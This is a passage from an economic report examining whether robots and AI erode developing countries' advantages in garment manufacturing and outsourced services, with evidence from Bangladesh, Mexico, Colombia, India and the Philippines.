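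Small failure rates also compound. If a production line has *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, a cycle runs without a fault with probability *pⁿ*. Fang and colleagues calculate that a 50-step line completes 61 per cent of its cycles without a fault if each step is 99 per cent reliable, and 95 per cent if each step is 99.9 per cent reliable. Aitu reports 97 per cent reliability for separating pieces of a single type of fabric. If every step on the 50-step line were only that reliable, about 22 per cent of cycles would be free of faults, so people would have to stay close by.

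Lou expects factories to test robots on single operations until 2028 and to start combining them at scale between 2028 and 2030. In the United States, CreateMe Technologies and two partners want to bring every stage of clothing production into one AI-driven system (Singsit, 2026, *CreateMe, Avalo and Laguna Fabrics partner on AI-driven apparel production*). That would come closer to what reshoring requires, but it is still a plan.

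### What Bangladesh stands to lose

Bangladesh's garment industry employs around 4 million people, brings in more than 80 per cent of export earnings and contributes roughly 11 per cent of GDP. Dong (2026), in *Why Bangladesh could be last hurrah for Asia’s development model*, argues that the main danger is companies no longer building factories in low-wage countries, rather than robots replacing these workers. This could happen as the cost gap between a worker in Dhaka and a machine in Guangdong narrows. Those countries would then also lose the taxes that factory wages support, which in Bangladesh help to pay for schools and clinics.

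Some rough figures show how far automation has narrowed the advantage of low wages. According to Aitu, seven Aini robots and other automatic equipment cut the workforce on one Chinese shirt line from 40 to 12, and the line makes up to 1,000 plain shirts a day. Each robot costs 308,000 yuan, and migrant workers in Chinese manufacturing earned an average of 5,126 yuan a month in 2025. Uddin (2026) reports in *Promise of better pay gives way to uncertainty* that a wage board in Bangladesh has just raised the minimum for one grade of garment worker from 12,500 to 17,000 taka a month.

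The table applies these figures to a line that makes 300,000 shirts a year, using the Seattle wage for the United States. It spreads the price of the robots over five years and converts at 7 yuan and 120 taka to the dollar.

| Wages and robots, per shirt | By hand (40 workers) | With robots (12 workers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $8.67 | $2.81 |
| China | $1.17 | $0.56 |
| Bangladesh | $0.23 | $0.27 |

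Robots cut the cost of making a shirt in the United States by two thirds, to $2.81, but that is still $2.58 more than sewing one by hand in Bangladesh. Even free robots would lower the American cost by at most 21 cents, because the 12 remaining workers account for $2.60 of it. The work stays in Asia unless transport, tariffs and delay add more than $2.58 to the cost of each imported shirt.

Bangladesh's advantage over China is much smaller, and robots shrink it from 94 cents a shirt to 33 cents. If Bangladeshi workers sew half as many shirts a day as Chinese workers, it shrinks to about 10 cents, which a buyer might pay for quicker delivery.

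In Bangladesh, the robots would add about 4 cents to the cost of a shirt, so factories have no reason to buy them yet. They would start to save money at a wage of about 22,000 taka a month. Garment workers had been demanding 30,000 before the recent increase. At that wage, employers would have a reason to replace some workers, even though a Bangladeshi shirt would still be cheaper than a Chinese one.

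These estimates cover a single product and rest on one company's showcase. They leave out maintenance, interest and the line's other new equipment, which makes the robots look cheaper than they are. But they also compare a minimum wage in Bangladesh with an average wage in China, which exaggerates Bangladesh's advantage. Aitu's parent company has warned investors that robots bring in very little of its revenue and may not succeed at scale. Its new factory should be able to make 10,000 robots a year once it adds a second production line in 2027. Even if each robot replaced three people, a full year's output would replace 30,000, less than 1 per cent of Bangladesh's garment workers.

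Automation is already affecting who gets garment jobs in Bangladesh. Women's share of the workforce has fallen from 80 per cent to below 55 per cent, and The Daily Star's *Women built the RMG might. Now they are losing ground* lists automation among the causes, along with layoffs, gender bias and skill gaps. The dismissals that followed the new minimum wage seem to have a different cause. Workers told Uddin that factories were singling out experienced employees and people seen in footage of the wage protests.

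Countries without a garment industry may be in a weaker position than Bangladesh, since they have yet to attract buyers. Manufacturing provides only 7.4 per cent of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa, so FII Institute's *AI-Led Growth and Jobs in the Emerging and Developing Economies* predicts that AI will destroy few existing jobs there but will close off labour-intensive manufacturing as a route to growth. The essay offers this as a sketch and gives no cost figures. On the figures above, the route is narrowing but still open, because a worker on Bangladesh's minimum wage still sews a shirt more cheaply than a Chinese robot line does. But Aitu's chief executive has told 叶 that the company is building robots because clothing production keeps leaving China for Southeast Asia. It is also selling them to factories in Vietnam, Thailand and Uzbekistan.

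## Has automation brought factories back to rich countries?

The erosion argument's third premise is that buyers who automate order less from low-wage countries. Factories in rich countries have used industrial robots for decades, and the evidence from them is mixed. Robots in American factories seem to have reduced Mexico's exports. But across rich countries, industries that installed more robots bought more from poorer countries, and few firms have moved production home.

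### What each kind of data can detect

A low-wage country can lose an order when a company closes a plant there and makes the product at home (reshoring), keeps production at home that it would otherwise have moved there (forgone offshoring), or moves the order to another low-wage country. In all three cases the first country exports less than it otherwise would, but a move between low-wage countries leaves developing economies as a group no worse off.

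| Data | Reshoring | Forgone offshoring | Move to another low-wage country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surveys of what firms have moved | Yes | Only if they ask about cancelled plans | Yes, if they ask where |
| Exports or jobs in one poor country | Yes, but looks like the other two | Yes, but looks like the other two | Yes, but looks like the other two |
| Rich countries' total imports from poorer ones | Yes, but looks like forgone offshoring | Yes, but looks like reshoring | No, because the total doesn't change |
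| New factory projects abroad | No | Yes, as a drop in projects | Yes, if the data give destinations |

Finding the cause is harder, because rising Mexican wages can both reduce Mexico's exports and lead American firms to buy robots. A simple comparison would then wrongly attribute the lost exports to the robots. The main studies of Mexico therefore use robot adoption in Europe to predict adoption in the United States. European factories are buying much the same machines, but they trade little with Mexico, so its wages should have little effect on how many robots they buy.

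### Mexico

Mexico sends more than 80 per cent of its exports to the United States, many of them from the car and electronics industries, which use a lot of robots. If automation in rich countries reduces orders to factories in poorer ones, the effect should be visible in Mexico.

*Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) followed 1,805 local labour markets in Mexico from 1990 to 2015. A market was highly exposed to American robots if, in 1990, many of its people worked in export plants in industries where the United States relied on Mexican imports and later installed many robots. Only 251 of the markets had any exposure.

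In a place with average exposure, the share of working-age people in private paid jobs grew by 0.43 percentage points less over the 25 years than it would have without American robots. Across the country, that amounts to about 270,000 jobs, or slightly more than one for each robot installed in the United States. The losses were largest among machine operators and people with little schooling. The effect appears only after 2000, as robots improved and spread. Exposed places were not already falling behind between 1970 and 1990.

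Faber also estimates that American robots cut the growth of Mexican exports between 2004 and 2014 by roughly 20 per cent. Unlike the result for jobs, this one disappears if every place counts equally, whatever its size, or if the comparison covers only places that had export plants in 1990.

The study cannot distinguish reshoring from forgone offshoring. But Mexico's exports grew throughout, and the share of people in private paid jobs rose by about 6.5 percentage points, so American robots slowed Mexico's expansion rather than reversing it. Much of the loss may therefore have come from factories that never moved to Mexico, although some plants may also have closed.

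Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, used Mexican tax records of what each municipality exported from 2004 to 2014, and where it went. They found that one more robot per thousand American workers left exports per worker to the United States about 6.7 per cent lower at the end of the decade than they would otherwise have been. The actual increase in robots was about half as large, so it would have lowered these exports by roughly 3 per cent.

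Artuc and colleagues found no effect on wage employment overall. Manufacturing jobs declined in areas where many occupations were easy to automate but increased elsewhere, and the two effects cancelled out. They suggest that firms in the areas that gained jobs had more skilled workers and could adopt new technology in response. Even in the areas that lost manufacturing jobs, total wage employment held steady, perhaps because service firms hired the displaced workers.

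The studies' findings on jobs probably differ partly because they measure exposure differently. Artuc and colleagues' measure depends on the mix of goods a town exports, while Faber's depends on the share of the town's workers who make exports. If two towns export only car parts, but export plants employ 40 per cent of workers in one and 1 per cent in the other, Artuc and colleagues' measure treats them as equally exposed. Faber's measure treats the first town as 40 times as exposed. If robots destroy jobs mainly in towns where a large share of workers make exports, Faber's method is more likely to detect the losses.

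The different base years may also matter. Faber classifies places by what they made in 1990, when robots were still rare. Artuc and colleagues use data from 2000 and 2004, when robots could already have changed what a town produced.

For these reasons, Faber's evidence on jobs in exposed towns seems stronger, but the national figure of 270,000 is less reliable. It comes from comparing towns with one another, so it leaves out anything that helped all of them, such as cheaper American goods. Such goods probably did help somewhat, since Artuc and colleagues found that more exposed areas bought more American raw materials and parts.

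Researchers disagree even on the direction of the effect on jobs. *The Future of Work in Latin America and the Caribbean*, an Inter-American Development Bank report (Ripani, Soler and colleagues, 2020), concludes that American robots reduced employment and wages in Colombia and Brazil while employment in Mexico rose.

### Colombia

Colombia had only 124 industrial robots in 2016, so researchers can study the effect of American robots there without separating out the effect of local ones. *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* (Kugler, Kugler and colleagues, 2020) uses social security records to estimate that American robots cost Colombia between 63,000 and 100,000 formal jobs from 2011 to 2016. In the most exposed industries, firms dismissed more people and hired fewer.

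*US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries* (Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo, 2025), a later paper by three of the same four researchers, reaches a milder conclusion. It tracked 2.9 million workers from 2009 to 2016 and found lower pay but no loss of employment. Workers in a highly exposed industry earned 1.4 per cent less over seven years than workers in an industry with little exposure. Those who changed firms within their industry avoided the loss of pay.

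The newer study follows people who already had jobs in 2009, so it would miss school-leavers whom exporters never hired. That might explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because dismissals rose with exposure in the first study, while fewer workers left their jobs in the second. The earlier estimate of job losses now looks doubtful.

The newer study also finds that American robots reduced Colombia's exports to the United States, but mainly in the primary sector (farming and raw materials). One would not expect this pattern if American factories were taking back assembly work.

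There is at least one documented case of production moving from Colombia to the United States. In 2016 the packaging company Group Phoenix expanded its plant in Virginia and moved 145 jobs there. Kugler and colleagues (2020) present this as an example of automation bringing work back to the United States, because the plastics industry uses many robots, but Virginia's governor credited a local manufacturing hub. So even when a factory is known to have moved, the reason can be unclear.

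### Automating at home and buying more abroad

Studies that cover more countries mostly suggest the opposite. *Robots, Tasks, and Trade* (Bastos, Artuc and Rijkers, 2020) examined trade from 1995 to 2015 between 26 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 181 countries outside it. When an industry in a rich country used 10 per cent more robots, its imports from those 181 countries rose by 6.1 per cent. The additional imports were mainly parts and components, as in the carmaker example in the previous section.

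The result gets stronger when Bastos and colleagues leave out cars, plastics and metals, the industries with the most robots. It also holds both before and after the 2008–2009 financial crisis, and when they allow for tariffs.

But the same 10 per cent increase in robots raised the rich country's exports to poorer countries by 11.8 per cent, almost twice as much as it raised imports from them. A car-parts supplier in a poor country gains from the rich country's extra imports, while a local manufacturer that competes with its exports loses. Automation in rich countries could therefore bring poor countries more export orders and still add to the "imported" deindustrialisation that Rodrik describes.

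The United States may be an exception. Faber points out that in an earlier version of the same research, the increase in imports disappeared when the analysis covered only the United States. That would make the Mexican findings easier to reconcile with the global ones, but it doesn't explain why American firms would behave differently.

In *Automation, trade and multinational activity*, Stapleton and Webb (2021) found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots went on to import more from lower-income countries and to open more subsidiaries there. They used a survey of manufacturers that ran from 1990 to 2016. To isolate the effect of robots, they used the text of patents to identify which tasks robots had become able to do, since a Spanish shoe or car-parts firm has little influence over what robotics researchers invent.

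The effect of robots depended on whether a firm had already moved production to lower-income countries. If it had not, robots led it to start. Stapleton and Webb attribute this to the fixed cost of operating abroad. In a hypothetical example, a Spanish firm could save €800,000 a year by having some parts made in Morocco, but finding and managing the supplier would cost €1 million a year. If robots lower the firm's prices and its sales double, the saving rises to €1.6 million, which exceeds the cost.

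Firms that were already buying heavily from lower-income countries no longer faced this cost. When they adopted robots, the value of what they bought from those countries did not change, but its share of their total imports fell. American companies have been sending assembly work to Mexico since the 1960s, so they may resemble this second group. Stapleton and Webb offer this only as a possible reason for the Mexican results.

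Their figures may also make automation look better for poorer countries than it is. Firms that automate take customers from firms that don't, and in Spain the firms without robots bought a larger share of their imports from lower-income countries. If those firms shrink, some of their foreign suppliers lose orders.

*Are Robots Shifting Foreign Direct Investments?* (de Nicola, Tan and Tang, 2026) matched robot numbers to new foreign investment projects among 65 countries from 2003 to 2021. When an industry's stock of robots at home grew by 1 per cent, its investment abroad grew by up to 0.8 per cent. The increase was concentrated in manufacturing and came mostly from a larger number of projects. The number of jobs per project did not change significantly.

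The 0.8 per cent is an upper estimate, obtained by using robot adoption in countries with similar incomes to rule out reverse causation. A simpler regression gives 0.1 per cent. Some of the investment also went from one rich country to another. The data record new projects but not closures, so they cannot show whether any existing factories moved back to their home countries. They are evidence against many firms keeping production at home that they would otherwise have offshored, since that should have reduced the number of new projects.

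Poorer countries can also use robots to defend their exports. DeStefano and Timmis (2021), in *Robots and Export Quality*, studied 59 countries from 2000 to 2015 and found that robots improved the quality of exported goods, most of all in developing countries. They rated a product as higher quality if it won a larger share of the American market than its price would predict. Even fairly basic machines helped. In developing countries, mechanical cutting robots improved quality more than laser cutters, which mattered more in rich countries.

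Using robots at home may protect a country's exports without protecting its workers. Artuc and colleagues found that areas of Mexico more exposed to Mexico's own robots lost wage jobs. Total employment did not fall, because people moved into informal work such as day labour and self-employment.

### Why firms bring work home

In surveys, few firms say they have brought production back because of robots. Artuc and colleagues cite a survey by Dachs and Zanker in which about 4 per cent of manufacturers in several European countries had moved some activity home between 2010 and 2012. New offshoring was considerably more common. Other surveys found higher shares, about 15 per cent of firms in the United Kingdom and 20 per cent of large companies in the United States. These figures count every firm that has moved anything back, so they don't show how much production returned.

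Firms often say they reshore because of the poor quality of foreign suppliers and the cost of transport. Faber cites a 2019 report by the EU agency Eurofound in which automation was among the three most common reasons European firms gave for reshoring. Delivery times, company reorganisations and being near customers also ranked high.

Research by De Backer and colleagues, which Artuc and colleagues summarise, comes closest to separating reshoring from offshoring that never happened. From 2000 to 2014, robot adoption in rich countries had no clear relationship with how much their industries bought from abroad. But from 2010 to 2014, when adoption was rapid, industries with more robots increased these purchases more slowly, especially labour-intensive industries. Multinational companies were no more likely to bring jobs or equipment home to countries that were automating faster. These findings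 suggest that if automation has deprived poor countries of factory work, it has done so mostly by keeping work from leaving rich countries.

Some studies do link robots to actual reshoring. Krenz and colleagues, whose results Kugler and colleagues report in the 2020 study, found that across 43 countries, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with 3.5 per cent more reshoring. Trade policy could also explain this association. A firm that moves production home to avoid a tariff then faces high wages, which give it a reason to buy robots, so the move leads to the automation.

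The better studies of robots take some account of trade policy. Faber, for example, studies a period in which Mexico entered a free-trade area with the United States and Canada. When Faber controls for the resulting tariff changes, as well as Chinese competition and the spread of computers, the estimated effect of American robots on Mexican jobs shrinks by almost a quarter.

But the Mexican, Colombian and Spanish data all end by 2016. The United States began raising tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and extended higher tariffs to most of its suppliers in 2025. Governments have also paid companies to build chip factories at home for national security. These policies could explain a new factory in Ohio, so it is weak evidence that robots have made Ohio competitive.

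Tariffs and automation should leave different patterns in trade data. A tariff on China raises the price of many kinds of Chinese goods but does not apply to the same goods from Vietnam, so it tends to shift orders from China to other countries. Mexico overtook China as the largest source of American imports in 2023, even though the evidence of harm from American robots is strongest for Mexico. Automation should reduce imports of the particular goods that machines can now make, whichever country they come from. If American imports of car wiring from Mexico, Vietnam and Morocco all fell, while imports of hand-finished goods from the same countries did not, robots would be the more likely cause. A tariff on every supplier would be harder to distinguish from automation, especially if it applied to only a few products.

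### From programmed robots to AI-controlled ones

Nearly all of this evidence concerns robots that repeat programmed movements. AI-controlled robots should have the same two opposing effects on orders from abroad. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the work still requires people.

Older robots left a great deal of work to people. In the Spanish survey, the least automated industries were leather and footwear, printing, and textiles and clothing. Clothing and shoes are among the first things that poor countries export, so the finding that robots increase imports is weak evidence of what will happen if robots become able to sew. Similarly, a carmaker that sells more cars buys more wiring from abroad only as long as people make the wiring more cheaply than machines do.

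Bastos and colleagues' economic model has the same limitation. In their simulations, cheaper robots in rich countries may raise wages in poorer ones, but the robots only get cheaper and never take on new tasks. Once the robots are doing every task they can, further price drops let firms produce more, which increases demand for people in the remaining tasks. AI could keep reducing the number of those tasks.

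The timing of past effects is another reason for concern. Faber found no harm to Mexican employment in the 1990s and clear harm after 2000, while De Backer and colleagues found slower offshoring only after 2010. If the damage grows as robots improve and spread, averages for 1990 to 2015 will understate future harm.

On the other hand, AI could make it easier for poorer countries to use robots themselves. Installing a robot and fitting it into a production line costs another 40 to 150 per cent of its purchase price, according to figures that Faber cites. The specialists who do this work are easier to find in the United States than in Mexico, which has been one reason to put robots in rich countries. A robot that adjusts to its surroundings and learns from examples should need less of this specialist work, making it more practical in Mexico or Vietnam. Today's sewing robots have not reached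 that point.

The Mexican and Colombian studies measure the effect of American robots, but most new robots now go to China, which competes much more directly with countries such as Bangladesh. None of these studies measures how many orders Chinese robots have kept from moving to poorer countries.

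## Call centres, software and other services sold abroad

If AI leads buyers to order less from developing economies, the effect should appear in services first. A company can take work back from an overseas call centre just by ending a contract, because the work is already delivered electronically, whereas taking work back from an overseas factory requires buying and installing robots.

### Why outsourced work suits AI

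Outsourcing firms profit from wage gaps between countries. *Has AI broken the Indian IT model*, a newsletter from the Indian stockbroker Zerodha, gives the example of work that costs $150 an hour in New York. An Indian firm has engineers in Bengaluru do it for a fraction of that and keeps the difference between their pay and the client's fee. For nearly three decades, such firms grew by hiring more engineers.

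Office work can move abroad only if the client can write down what it wants, send the material electronically and check the result from a distance. Resetting passwords, testing software and copying invoices into a database all meet these conditions. These tasks suit an AI agent for much the same reasons. The instructions exist in writing, the material is already digital, and records of past work include examples of good results.

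Distance also adds almost nothing to the price of a service, so an AI agent competes directly with the foreign worker's wage. In the 2010s Genfour, an automation company, estimated that a client could replace a $50,000 office worker at home with a $20,000 one abroad, or with software costing $5,000 or less. The Philippine outsourcing industry still grew from 1.17 million workers in 2017 to 1.89 million in 2025. The software robots of that period mostly followed fixed rules and could do little for a customer who explained a problem badly. Generative AI can help such a customer, so the difference in price is a more serious threat to offshore workers now.

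Exporters can use AI too. An Indian firm that maintains a bank's software might keep the contract and do the work with fewer people, in which case India would lose jobs but not the export revenue.

Many jobs could be lost. India has about 36 per cent of the global market and employs more than 4 million people in the industry, according to *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026). The Philippine industry employed 1.8 million people in 2024, or 3.8 per cent of all workers, and its revenue was equivalent to 8.2 per cent of GDP, according to AMRO, an organisation that monitors East Asian economies. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* puts the number of workers at about 1.3 million, but that matches the industry's own count for 2019, so it is probably out of date.

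### An early assistant in Philippine call centres

The best-known study of AI in customer support is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). It followed 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered questions by chat for an American software company. In 2020 and 2021 the company gave them, group by group, an AI assistant that suggested replies. With it, they resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers gained most, while the most experienced barely gained. The assistant also made the English of workers outside the United States more fluent.

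A gain like this need not destroy jobs. If each worker resolves 15 per cent more problems, 13 per cent fewer workers can handle the same volume. But if the lower cost leads clients to send 15 per cent more work, employers need as many workers as before.

The study is now out of date because it covered a workplace where a person still handled every conversation. AI agents can now deal with some customers alone. If they handled half of all conversations, the total volume would have to double, rather than grow by 15 per cent, to keep the same number of people employed.

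### What job listings show

Several studies use online job listings to look for the effect of generative AI. Most compare how listings changed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 for two groups: occupations that AI could easily replace, and other occupations. If listings for call-centre staff fell by 30 per cent while listings for electricians fell by 10 per cent, this method would attribute 10 percentage points of the call-centre decline to the general state of the economy and only the remaining 20 to AI.

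In South Asia, generative AI reduced monthly job listings by about 20 per cent in the white-collar occupations that are most exposed to it and easiest to replace. The estimate comes from the World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025), which uses a database of 28 million listings from 2020 to 2025.

The *World Development Report 2026* gives a much smaller fall, of 1.6 per cent, from the same research. This figure measures how much more firms with many AI-exposed jobs cut their hiring than firms with few, by comparing a firm a quarter of the way down the exposure ranking with one three quarters of the way down. Most firms hire for a mixture of jobs, so a large fall in a few occupations can be a small fall for the firm. If 8 per cent of a firm's listings are for jobs in which listings drop by 20 per cent, and nothing else changes, its total listings drop by 1.6 per cent.

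The slowdown was greater among globally connected firms, such as the South Asian subsidiaries of multinationals, than among local firms without foreign customers. AI replacing exported work could explain this difference, but so could local firms' slower adoption of AI.

The widest study, *Who Takes the Hit?* (Yu and Huang, 2026), covers 555 million job listings in 84 economies from 2021 to mid-2025. It ranks occupations by how easily AI could replace workers. In high-income countries, listings for the more replaceable half of occupations fell by 5.8 per cent relative to the other half, and the gap grew over time. In low- and middle-income countries, the effect was much smaller and statistically insignificant.

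| Study | Where | Comparison | Change after ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World Bank | South Asia | Most replaceable white-collar occupations with others | Listings down about 20% |
| *World Development Report 2026* | South Asia | More exposed firms with less exposed firms | Listings down 1.6% |
| Yu and Huang | 42 high-income economies | More replaceable half of occupations with the rest | Listings down 5.8% |
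| Yu and Huang | 42 low- and middle-income economies | More replaceable half of occupations with the rest | No significant change |

The last row is consistent with the first. It pools India with dozens of countries that use little AI and sell few services abroad. Among countries with similar incomes, Yu and Huang found larger losses where people speak better English and where digital services make up more of the country's trade. Both conditions apply to India and the Philippines. The South Asian study also singles out a narrower group of occupations, where one would expect a bigger fall.

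Some of the 20 per cent may still have another cause. ChatGPT appeared while central banks were raising interest rates and technology companies were ending a pandemic hiring boom. Comparing occupations doesn't remove the effect of a slump that hits programmers much harder than electricians. Yu and Huang adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, which makes their result for rich countries more convincing.

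Job listings can also fall without anyone losing a job, if fewer employees resign and need replacing. At Infosys, one of India's largest software exporters, the share of staff in its main business who resign each year has dropped from 14.3 to 12.7 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026). In a workforce of 332,542, that means about 5,000 fewer people to replace each year. Staff may be staying because other firms have stopped hiring, so the drop is hardly good news for new graduates.

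### Freelancers felt it first

Betai and Chen found much larger losses on a website where clients, mainly in the United States, Australia and Britain, hire freelancers, many of them in South Asia. They used a GPT model to rate how well AI could perform each of more than 2,700 skills. Programming, proofreading and typing ranked near the top, and soldering and firefighting near the bottom. They then compared contracts for different skills from January 2022 to December 2024.

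For a skill with an average rating, the number of contracts going to developing countries fell by 34 per cent, and their total value by 43 per cent, relative to a hypothetical skill that AI can't do at all. (The slides also give 53 per cent for value, but 43 fits the rest of the results.) The estimates imply that contracts for proofreading fell by about 31 per cent relative to contracts for soldering. Freelancers in rich countries saw no such effect.

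People who stayed on the site won 37 per cent fewer contracts each, but their contracts were worth 41 per cent more on average, so their earnings did not change significantly. The number of active freelancers dropped by 35 per cent, and the losses fell mainly on those who stopped finding work. The top 1 per cent of freelancers also took a much larger share of the jobs and earnings.

Clients can drop freelancers at any time, but contracts with outsourcing companies can run for years, so the freelance figures probably overstate what has happened to the large exporters so far. They also show that cheaper, AI-assisted work doesn't always bring in enough new orders to keep everyone busy.

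### India: more exports, fewer openings

At first, India's exporters seemed to be benefiting from AI. Ohnsorge (2026), in slides also titled *Jobs, AI, and Trade*, reports that South Asia's outsourcing industry adopted AI quickly and advertised fewer jobs after ChatGPT appeared. Yet India's exports of computer services surged up to mid-2025, according to data from its central bank. Buyers were ordering more from India, contrary to the erosion argument's third premise, but job openings were not growing to match.

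The big software companies have since grown slowly. In July–September 2026, revenue rose by 2.3 per cent on the previous quarter at HCLTech, 1.2 per cent at Infosys and 0.5 per cent at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of them, and was flat at Wipro, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026).

The top five firms added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The 2025 figure was so low largely because TCS's workforce shrank by nearly 20,000 in a single quarter, through ordinary departures and a restructuring that cut about 6,000 jobs. TCS has now grown for three quarters in a row, to 598,056 employees, but still has about 15,000 fewer than the 613,069 it had in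 mid-2025. Infosys has added only 551 people in a year. An industry analyst told Business Standard that the top five, which employ more than a million people, are heading for their smallest intake in a decade.

Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, says firms are not replacing everyone they lay off in software maintenance, manual testing and basic technical support, especially those with five to 12 years' experience. Sharma attributes this to AI reducing routine work. Demand for specialists in AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity is growing by about 16 per cent a year, but a laid-off software tester may not have those skills.

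New graduates make up 60 to 65 per cent of the big firms' net hiring, which seems to conflict with the research on listings, where entry-level workers in South Asia have lost the most. Graduates are cheap to employ, and AI may let them do work that once needed someone more senior. The big firms may also still be taking graduates while smaller ones, which advertise many of the jobs in the listings data, have cut back. Neither set of figures is enough to tell which explanation is right.

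Indian IT companies do sell AI services, which now bring TCS $3.1 billion a year. Business Today's *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* (2026) asks whether such sales are new business or replace older services. The companies' total revenue is barely growing, so much of the AI revenue probably replaces older sales.

Clients seem to be getting a good part of the savings from AI. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists pressure on prices from AI among the reasons for weak demand, along with economic uncertainty and geopolitical tension. But Dhruvaraj's *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (2026) reports that profit margins have held at 24 per cent at TCS and 21 per cent at Infosys. If a firm's prices fall and its margin doesn't, its costs must have fallen too, and most of an outsourcing firm's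 costs are wages.

The ratings agency Crisil expects revenue and staff growth to stay weak until at least early 2028, according to *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (Sangeetha, 2026).

The slow growth of these firms may also make India's position look worse than it is. Many multinationals now run their own offices in India instead of hiring a company like TCS. The head of the Philippine industry association told GMA Network that India has more than 1,800 of these offices. When an American bank moves work from TCS to its own Bengaluru office, TCS loses a contract but India keeps the export and probably most of the jobs. This might help explain how India's exports surged while its best-known exporters struggled. The number of offices also suggests that multinationals still think Indian staff are worth employing, though it is a poor measure of how many people work in them.

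### The Philippines: still growing, but more slowly

The Philippines depends more on call centres, which AI might be expected to hit hardest. Its outsourcing industry is nevertheless still adding jobs, according to IBPAP, the industry association:

| Year | Revenue | Workers | Workers added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $32.5 billion | 1.57 million | 120,000 |
| 2023 | $35.5 billion | 1.70 million | 130,000 |
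| 2024 | $38.0 billion | 1.82 million | 120,000 |
| 2025 | $40.3 billion | 1.89 million | 70,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | $42.3 billion | 1.94 million | 50,000 |

Revenue per worker was about $21,000 in both 2022 and 2025. If AI had been doing much of the work, one might expect revenue to have grown much faster than the number of workers, as long as prices held up.

Some of the growth came at the expense of other countries. The Philippines' share of the industry's workers worldwide rose from 15 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in 2025. On those rounded figures, the global workforce grew by roughly 6 per cent in three years while the Philippine workforce grew by 20 per cent, so about two thirds of the new Philippine jobs would have come from a larger share of the market. If the countries that lost share were developing economies such as India, those jobs were a gain for the Philippines but not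 for developing economies as a group.

Contact centres, the largest part of the industry, expect revenue to rise from 2.09 trillion pesos to 2.20 trillion in 2026 and to employ about 1.73 million workers, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines weaponizes GenAI to snatch market share from India's BPOs* (2026). Revenue would grow by 5 per cent, but AMRO expects consumer prices to rise by 6 per cent that year, so the revenue would buy slightly less in the Philippines.

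In 2022 the industry aimed for $59 billion in revenue and 2.5 million workers by 2028. In July 2026 it cut those targets to between $43.3 billion and $50.5 billion in revenue and between 1.85 million and 2.14 million workers, according to BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026). Even the top of the new range is 360,000 workers below the old target. At the bottom, revenue would be 7 per cent higher than in 2025 with 40,000 fewer workers, the same pattern that India's listings and exports suggested.

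Like forgone offshoring in manufacturing, most of this loss would involve no closures.

### Could AI enlarge the market?

The economist Richard Baldwin expects AI to help service exporters. Before ChatGPT was released, he and Rikard Forslid argued that digital technology would let more poor countries grow by selling services, as India did. In a talk in Tokyo, Baldwin (2024) contrasted a toaster factory with an office that writes reports on marketing toasters. The factory makes a fixed product, so better machines mean fewer workers. The office's staff never finish everything they would like to do before the deadline, so if they work faster, they do more.

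AI translation could bring in new exporters. RIETI's *The Unexpected Consequences of GenAI for Globalization*, a summary of the talk, describes AI as a way around language barriers and cultural differences. On the website that Betai and Chen studied, nearly 94 per cent of freelancers gave English as their main language. An accountant in Peru or Vietnam who writes poor English could now serve an American client. But Indians and Filipinos would lose some contracts to these new exporters, because good English has been part of what they sell.

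Baldwin's case also rested on the claim that generative AI "does not work on its own" and is a tool, like office software. That was a fair description of most AI products in 2024, but agents can work on a task for hours without a person. A client with a backlog can give it to an agent instead of sending it abroad.

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamas reach a less obvious conclusion in a theoretical model, which IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* summarises. They assume that rich countries control most of the computing power and ask how much the AI knows:

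- If it knows about as much as an ordinary office worker, poorer countries can use it as extra staff. Their most capable people then move up to harder problems, and the country may even start to export advanced services.
- If it knows as much as an expert, rich countries gain a large supply of problem-solvers. These need more routine work done to support them, so demand for outsourcing rises.

The second case requires that firms have some reason not to give the routine work to AI as well. They might save scarce computing power for the most valuable tasks, but this reason weakens as AI gets cheaper. Related work by the same authors on jobs within firms is less encouraging. It suggests that autonomous AI could replace the least knowledgeable workers while the most knowledgeable continue to gain.

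Studies of actual trade have had mixed results. The *World Development Report 2026* cites one by Stapleton and O'Kane (2021) in which AI increased the offshoring of services to developing countries, and another by Bastos and Nayyar (2026) in which it had no measurable effect. These results and India's export figures are a reason not to generalise from freelancers. So far there is better evidence that AI has slowed hiring in exported services than that it has reduced the exports themselves.

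### A few good jobs

AI may threaten only a small share of jobs in poorer countries, but those jobs are often among the best. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided 2 per cent of jobs but 19 per cent of economic growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the *World Development Report 2026*. These industries also serve customers at home, so these figures cover more than exports. In the Philippines, outsourcing is the second-largest source of foreign exchange, and its workers spend their wages in local shops and restaurants, which employ people with less schooling.

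According to Dawn, a background study for the report found that the jobs AI could automate in poorer countries are often formal, better-quality service jobs, many in occupations held mainly by women. The people who do these jobs already work online, so AI can replace them fairly quickly. Many workers whose jobs AI could improve lack reliable internet, so their gains will take longer.

A laid-off call-centre worker can look for another office job in Chicago, but there may be very few in Amman or Cairo. Some countries in the Middle East and North Africa have youth unemployment above 25 to 30 per cent, and educated young people are the worst affected. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have all tried to create work for them by becoming regional centres for service exports.

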